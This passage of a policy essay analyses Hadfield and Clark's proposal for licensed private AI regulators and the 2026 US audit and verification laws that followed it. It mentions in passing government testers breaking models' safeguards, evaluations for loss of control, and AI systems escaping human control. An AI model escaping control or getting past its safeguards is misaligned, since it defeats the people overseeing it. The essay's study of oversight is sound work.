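Hadfield and Clark also hope that a global market would support more regulators. This argument is good when applied to facial recognition or hiring software, which have many suppliers around the world, but weaker for frontier models, because the same few companies develop them wherever they are sold.

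### Outcomes that governments can count

The scheme also depends on governments being able to state their goals in a form they can check. Road accidents suit this well. If one regulator's clients drive 100 million miles a year and crash about once per million miles, the government will see 100 crashes, give or take 10 by chance, so it can soon tell whether another regulator's clients are doing much worse.

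Deaths are rarer, so their rate takes longer to measure. If a given number of trials produces no failures, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about three divided by that number. A fleet of cars would therefore have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it kills fewer than one person per 100 million miles.

This method does not work for catastrophes. Suppose a government wants each frontier developer to have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If ten developers went ten years without one, the government could only conclude that the yearly risk was below about 3 in 100, which is thirty times its limit. The developers would also have replaced their models many times by then, so even this conclusion might not apply to the current ones. If a catastrophe did happen, the evidence would come too late to prevent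 it.

Governments would have to use substitutes, such as how often attackers get past a model's safeguards in tests. These are useful, but companies can learn to do well on the substitute without reducing the danger. Clark and Hadfield mention the carmakers whose software recognised an emissions test and adjusted the engine to pass it. (They name Volvo, but the company at the centre of that scandal was Volkswagen.)

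Proxy measures cause problems even in legal services, where real outcomes such as missing client money are far easier to measure than the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack. The Legal Services Board assessed regulators on such things as timeliness, internal governance and the quality of their decisions. In the Ministry of Justice review, Lloyd warned that a regulator could satisfy every procedural requirement and still fail to reduce harm.

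The government could check regulators better by attacking the systems itself. Hadfield and Clark suggest that officials try to break into drone algorithms to see whether the regulator's procedures hold up. The same could work for frontier models. If government testers often broke models that a regulator had passed, the government would have a good reason to suspend the regulator's licence. A failed attack would prove less, since someone more skilled might succeed. The government would also need its own first-rate testers, and Hadfield and Clark think it has trouble recruiting them.

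### Who interprets the principles

When no metric is suitable, a government can set a principle instead. Hadfield and Clark's examples include a "reasonably low" accident rate for self-driving cars and a ban on hiring practices with an "unjustifiable" disparate impact on protected groups. Someone still has to decide what accident rate is reasonably low and which differences in hiring an employer can justify.

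The Legal Services Act has the same weakness. It sets nine objectives, including protecting consumers, promoting competition and improving access to justice. Lloyd criticised the board for not prioritising them clearly enough. According to Rose, the justice committee found "scant evidence" that the access-to-justice objective had led regulators to take proactive steps to improve access. The MPs concluded that improving access to justice was the government's responsibility.

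Hadfield and Clark have a partial answer to this. In their scheme, a public licensing body judges whether regulators satisfy the principle, and it can answer to elected politicians in a way that an industry standards committee does not. But private regulators would still make some of the value choices, because those choices can be built into their methods.

In facial recognition, for example, one regulator might require training data that represents every demographic group, while another tests whether the finished system is equally accurate for each group. These are different ideas of fairness, and a system trained on representative data can still make more mistakes with some groups than with others. If the government licenses both regulators, each company can choose the idea of fairness that suits it. Some democratic deficit therefore remains, though it is smaller than under self-regulation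 because the government has approved all the options.

### Transparency and appeals

Private regulators would have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, and some of their tests would work only if kept secret. Freedom-of-information laws mostly cover public bodies. Clark and Hadfield complain that trade secrecy and software contracts often prevent scrutiny of the algorithms US courts use in bail and sentencing decisions, and a private regulator's software could create the same problem.

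Hadfield and Clark accept that an extra layer could make regulation more complex and opaque, and so easier for bad actors to exploit. A licensing law could require private regulators to publish their requirements, penalties and overall results, and to show everything else to the government. Hadfield and Clark do not discuss such disclosure rules or set out a procedure for appeals.

A company that disliked a decision could dispute it under its contract or switch regulators, but people harmed by a lenient regulator would have no contract with it. Since a 1987 case about the Takeover Panel, English courts have been able to review some decisions by private bodies that perform public functions. In the United States, constitutional and administrative law applies mostly to the government, so an injured person might have to challenge the licensing agency instead. That would also be difficult, because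 American courts have presumed since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that they cannot review a federal agency's decision not to enforce the law.

### Limits on private power in the United States

Congress also faces limits on how much power it can give to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry impose wages and hours on the rest. Four years later, the Court upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

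The Court made a similar distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services, for example in rural areas. A private non-profit company estimates how much money the fund will need, which helps determine what the companies pay. The advocacy group Consumers' Research argued that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had unlawfully handed its power to the non-profit. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, because the non-profit only advises the FCC, which makes the final decision.

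A private AI regulator would write requirements, inspect companies and fine them. Hadfield and Clark answer doubts about its legitimacy by arguing that licensing keeps the final say with the government. This is a reasonable political answer, but it may not be enough in court, because a government can control who holds a licence without controlling what the holder does to a particular company. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, probably could not expel a member firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision.

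Congress could lower the legal risk by having an agency approve each regulator's requirements and hear appeals before serious penalties took effect. But this would slow the regulators down, and speed is one of the main reasons for having them. (The federal doctrine limits Congress, while state legislatures have to follow their own constitutions.)

Hadfield and Clark worry that legislators might start dictating the methods of regulation after a serious accident. If companies expected this, they would have less reason to cooperate with private regulators. But voters may well want legislators to intervene after a disaster, and a government that promised not to would be less accountable.

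### Licences across borders

AI companies sell in many countries, and Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to do the same. Each government would license the regulators that met its own required outcomes, so governments would not have to agree on common rules. A company could use one regulator to enter several markets.

Hadfield and Clark illustrate this with seven imaginary regulators that check whether facial recognition treats demographic groups fairly. Regulators 1 to 3 audit the training data. Regulators 4 to 6 run statistical tests on samples of the system's results, and Regulator 7 uses panels of people, like juries, to judge test cases. In the example, Canada trusts all seven regulators, Japan does not trust the panels, and the United Arab Emirates does not trust the data audits.

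| Regulator the company hires | Method | Canada | Japan | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | Audit of training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4, 5 or 6 | Statistical tests of results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Human panels | Yes | No | Yes |

A company that hires Regulator 1 can sell in Canada and Japan without passing the other regulators' tests. If it hires Regulator 4, it can sell in Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. A client of Regulator 7 can sell in Canada and the United Arab Emirates, but would have to hire a second regulator, such as Regulator 6, to enter Japan. Each country can still set its own demographic targets, so a company might have to meet different targets in Canada and Japan even with the same regulator.

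Hadfield and Clark think the model could work even with the United States and China as rivals, because governments do not have to agree on technical standards. The model would still put pressure on governments to conform. A company that wants access to all three markets in the example will usually choose Regulator 4, 5 or 6, unless another combination is cheaper. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that clients of Regulator 7 might also lobby Japan to accept it, but argue that Japan would at least keep the legal right to change its mind.

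Poorer countries could save money by relying on checks that richer ones had already made. In 2019, Clark and Hadfield warned that if governments in general relied on each other's checks, they might all invest too little in oversight. The 2026 article still mentions the savings but not this risk.

### The Medical Device Single Audit Program

Medical device regulation already puts part of this idea into practice. In 1992 regulators from the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union started a task force with industry to develop a common system of regulation. The group disbanded in 2011 without achieving uniform practice. Its successor started a less ambitious project, the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which became fully operational in 2017. A manufacturer pays one private organization for an audit, and regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United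 States accept the report.

The program also checks the auditors through "witnessed audits", in which its assessors watch an auditing organization at work and report to both the organization and the program. The auditors are independent of the manufacturers, unlike Boeing's certifiers, and have a formal supervisor, which the credit rating agencies do not.

According to Clark and Hadfield, the number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. At that point there were 14 auditing organizations, some still on probation. Much of the growth probably came from a legal deadline, because Canada had announced that from January 2019 it would accept only this program's certificates for devices that needed one. This fits Hadfield and Clark's view that a legal requirement can create a market for private regulation.

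In this program, governments set the standards, which may be highly prescriptive, and the auditors only check whether manufacturers meet them. Several governments rely on a quality-management standard from ISO, the organization whose AI standards Hadfield and Clark criticise. The audits cover how a manufacturer runs its business, while national regulators still decide which devices it may sell. The program is good evidence that private auditors can serve several countries at once, but it doesn't test whether they can turn a required outcome into workable rules.

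In 2019, Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge the program's results. They expected it to resist capture better than a national scheme would, because an auditor that captured one government would be unlikely to capture five or six. This protection depends on each government doing some of its own checking, because if they all rely on the same witnessed audits, an auditor has only one set of checks to get past.

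## How far governments have adopted the idea

American states began passing laws on outside checks of AI companies in 2026. The new laws in California, Illinois and Virginia deal with the narrower task of auditing and do not create a regulatory market. An auditor checks a company against rules that someone else, sometimes the company itself, has written. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would write their own requirements, and every regulated company would have to hire one.

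### From a workshop to a bill

Hadfield was the first director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society at the University of Toronto. In April 2024 the institute brought together 33 experts to work out how governments could put regulatory markets into practice, and it published their report in 2025. According to the institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI*, the foundations were in place but three areas needed more work. Governments lacked technical expertise, responsive procedures and clear goals for safe AI, and the market lacked licensing systems, insurance and guidance. Pilot projects would then have to test the licensing and evaluation tools.

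These gaps are large because a government without clear goals or expertise can't judge who deserves a licence. The Schwartz Reisman Institute nevertheless called the idea "no longer just theoretical". Its example was the Canadian telecoms company TELUS, which worked with a firm called Armilla AI to evaluate a customer service tool. A company can arrange this kind of third-party testing without a licensed regulator.

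The idea reached legislators mainly through Fathom, the nonprofit that Hadfield advises. Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, meaning that it promoted the bill from outside the legislature. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Hadfield wrote that "my colleagues at Fathom and I" developed the independent verification organization (IVO) a decade ago. This is her own account, though the date roughly fits her 2017 book. She and Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, present IVOs as a form of regulatory market in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*.

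Fathom changed an essential part of the design by letting AI companies choose whether to be verified. Those that opt in get a trusted signal and more legal certainty, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom was looking for legislators in more states to introduce such bills, which would give companies some legal immunity if they proved they met safety standards. Legal protection would therefore create the demand that Hadfield and Clark wanted to create with a legal duty. Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers could charge verified companies less and that governments could buy only from them.

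Under a voluntary system, the companies that most need a regulator can stay out. In the Washington Examiner, Hadfield supported voluntary markets for risks such as unreliable business software, but wrote that catastrophic risks are "too consequential to leave optional".

### The versions of SB 813

In 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text of SB 813, an unrelated bill, with a proposal for regulating AI. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would have had to submit a plan for dealing with dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that escape human control. Once designated, an organization would have certified AI models and applications that met its requirements and decertified those that did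 not.

In the first version, a company sued over an injury or property damage had an affirmative defence if the AI system held a certificate at the time, so it could defeat the claim even if the victim proved everything else. A later version replaced this with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could overcome by proving that the developer had been careless.

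Under SB 813, private organizations would have set requirements for AI companies, and the state would have judged the organizations' plans. This was the closest the bill came to a regulatory market. But participation would have been voluntary, and the affirmative defence would have made a lenient certifier dangerous, because its clients could have used a weak certificate to avoid paying people they harmed.

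By January 2026, the bill no longer offered companies protection against lawsuits. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a version in which a new state commission would designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), which would still certify and decertify AI systems. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that this version lacked "clear incentives". The objection was reasonable, since companies would be volunteering for scrutiny for little in return.

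In June McNerney moved much of the design work from private organizations to the state. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 1 hearing, describes a seven-member commission with the attorney general, the head of the state accountancy board, and representatives of business, workers, academia and civil society. The commission would have published two sets of standards. Minimum compliance standards would show whether an AI system met the requirements of state law. Advanced safety standards would identify systems that went well beyond those requirements, and IVOs would specialise in assessing systems against them. Outside experts could propose advanced standards, but the commission would evaluate the proposals.

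Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and its standards, and stated that no company needs an audit or an IVO to develop or operate AI in California. One of the last changes, which CalMatters also records, narrowed the law's definition of an audit. Under the earlier wording, an auditor would have assessed whether an AI system met minimum requirements for matters such as safety and security. Under the final wording, the auditor assesses the company's "internal controls, processes, or systems" for complying with state law, though an IVO must still have expertise in assessing the risks of AI itself.

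Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026, as Chapter 179 of that year's laws.

### Supporters and opponents

The best argument for SB 813 was that California kept failing to require audits because nobody had decided who was fit to perform them. Legislators had removed audit requirements from the state's 2025 law on frontier models and another on companion chatbots. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups had opposed a separate bill on auditors, saying that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked professional standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle was the absence of rules on auditors' competence and independence. A law that set those rules would make it easier to require audits later.

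Other supporters made an argument closer to Hadfield and Clark's. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, praised the June version as a "market-based" approach in which the state would set outcomes and independent experts would verify them. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked that the commission could update technical requirements without waiting for new legislation. The August amendments removed much of what both groups had praised.

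The Chamber and TechNet also opposed SB 813, although the bill addressed their complaint about unqualified auditors. The Chamber doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet warned that companies would face conflicting standards from different states.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed the August amendments but opposed the bill. It wanted legislators to decide which uses of AI need outside verification before creating a class of official verifiers. It also complained that applicants needed no minimum experience or accreditation, and that California might diverge from international standards such as ISO's. For high-risk uses of AI, it preferred the management-based regulation that Hadfield and Clark consider inadequate, in which companies run risk-management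 programmes and assess the impact of their own systems.

The Business Software Alliance's most convincing objection concerned lawsuits. The bill made an audit relevant in court if the auditor had followed a standard "identified" under the law, but it did not specify who identifies a standard or how. The group feared that companies would buy audits defensively, in case a court held the lack of one against them. The final law prevents liability based solely on failure to comply with a standard, but it still does not expressly stop a plaintiff from using the absence of an audit as evidence of carelessness.

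Its argument about timing is weaker. If a state requires audits first and looks for qualified auditors afterwards, companies may have to hire whoever is available.

### The law compared with the proposal

The final text of California's SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the rules for designating IVOs (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

| Element | Hadfield and Clark's proposal | SB 813 as signed |
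|---|---|---|
| State designation | The government licenses regulators that show they can achieve its outcomes | The agency designates auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks |
| Removal | The government can suspend or revoke a licence if a regulator's clients do badly | The agency writes procedures for suspension and termination, on grounds such as conflicts of interest, false statements and poor records |
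| Government-set outcomes | Metrics or principles | None |
| Compulsory purchase | Every target must hire a regulator | No company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit |
| Competition rules | Several regulators, easy switching and possibly caps on market share | None |
| Payment | Targets pay their regulator | The company may pay market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result |
| Enforcement powers | Regulators can impose requirements, inspect and collect fines | None for IVOs |
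| Effect in court | Not part of the basic mechanism | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

SB 813's lack of required outcomes matters as much as its lack of a duty to buy regulatory services. The bill's grounds for removing an IVO concern the IVO's own conduct, not its clients' safety record. California could probably still act against an incompetent IVO, but it has no target to measure results against.

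The payment rule stops an AI company from paying extra for a good report, but not from switching to a more lenient IVO. SB 813 also requires IVOs to be free of the assessed company's control, and to report changes in their funding to the agency and the legislature each year.

Hadfield and Clark might also dislike how California will choose its standards. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and it must align its criteria with existing professional standards where practicable. Hadfield and Clark criticise similar committee work at ISO, although in California a public agency makes the final decision and reports to the legislature.

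The law is therefore a system of official recognition for auditors. It could become the licensing part of a regulatory market if California later set outcomes and made verification compulsory. An IVO does not have to report until at least a year after its designation. If the agency uses all the time it has, the first reports will arrive in 2029.

The influence of Hadfield's work on SB 813 is well documented through Fathom, but when the governor signed the bill, McNerney credited the governor's expert panel on AI, saying that the law carried out one of its main recommendations (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

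### Registers and compulsory audits

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), it creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Nobody may offer or perform an AI audit without registering (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). AB 1405 is stricter than SB 813 in this respect, because auditors must register but don't have to become IVOs. It doesn't require AI companies to hire auditors, so it doesn't create a regulatory market either.

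Illinois did the reverse with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law makes frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue hire an independent auditor every year. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor must report, among other things, any material breach of the law, the state of the company's internal controls and the auditor's own conflicts of interest. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs. State officials can read the report, and the developer must publish a summary of it.

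This creates paying customers, as Hadfield and Clark wanted, but it does not create private regulators. Each developer writes its own plan for managing catastrophic risk, and the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its plan, so a developer with a weak plan could pass. Illinois also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which may be difficult in a field where experts have agreed on few. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

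Virginia has so far only directed a legislative commission, through HB 797, to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider that legislation in early 2027. The study could lead to a regulatory market or a register of auditors like California's.

A bill in Ohio is closer to Fathom's model. According to Hadfield and Freedman, it would give developers that submit to a licensed IVO the presumption of reasonable care that California dropped. A bill that the New York State Assembly (2026) received in July would have third parties audit developers' compliance with the state's transparency and safety requirements.

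### Anthropic's call for compulsory evaluation

In 2024 Anthropic, the company Clark co-founded, argued that some form of third-party testing would eventually be legally required, but that governments and companies should experiment first. By June 2026 it wanted binding rules, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory third-party testing of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model, and cited the Federal Aviation Administration as an example, despite its record with Boeing.

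Anthropic published a policy framework alongside his essay. The framework, as quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would require developers to engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, then publish its own opinion of the risks. The developer could protect confidential information but generally could not restrict what else the evaluator published. This would have given the METR investigators at OpenAI much more freedom.

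Anthropic's framework goes beyond an Illinois-style audit because the evaluator judges the danger as well as the developer's compliance. But it is not a regulatory market, because the evaluator does not set requirements for the developer and Anthropic suggests only that governments explore licensing. Anthropic also suggests public or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer, whereas Hadfield and Clark rely on fees from the regulated companies to attract investment. Clark's position at Anthropic does not by itself show that the framework came from his proposal.

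### The federal bill

The closest thing to a regulatory market in American legislation is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would require every large frontier developer to retain at least one federally licensed IVO (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Hadfield publicly supported the draft and wrote that it built on the IVO model. IAPP's *A view from DC* linked it to Illinois's mandatory audits, which the draft expanded by adding licensed verifiers.

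Obernolte introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill includes both auditing and licensed regulation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. A "very large" developer must also retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and other precautions are good enough. A developer is very large if, over three years, it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

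An applicant for an IVO licence proposes its own metrics, technologies and methods, and a procedure for prescribing corrections. The Commerce Department grants the licence only if it finds the plan adequate to achieve the required outcome. It must revoke the licence if models the IVO has verified fail to achieve that outcome, unless the IVO identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. It must also revoke the licence if new technology has made the IVO's methods obsolete. These provisions closely follow Hadfield and Clark's mechanism.

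The bill states the outcome as a principle, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is defined as a material risk of contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A very dangerous model could therefore pass if it were useful enough. The bill leaves much of the judgement about such trade-offs, such as how many deaths a medical breakthrough is worth risking, to the IVOs and the department that licenses them.

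IVOs would have less power than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators. They would report at least every six months and recommend corrections, but could not fine a developer. The government would go to court for penalties of up to $1 million a day if a developer refused to hire an IVO, denied it access or failed to respond to its reports. The bill sets no specific penalty for rejecting a recommendation. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model. Because the government would keep these powers, the scheme should be easier to defend against the constitutional objections to private regulators.

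The provision on lawsuits is more worrying. A licensed IVO could not be sued over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, since a single claim could bankrupt a small testing organization. But credit rating agencies had similar protection, and this bill would leave losing a licence as almost the only penalty for careless work.

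That threat depends on having other IVOs to take over. The U.S. House of Representatives bill does not cap market share, and the duty to hire an IVO could take effect when only one has a licence. The bill does require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs, their independence from the AI industry and the barriers to entering the market.

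Congress has been slow to act on AI. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).
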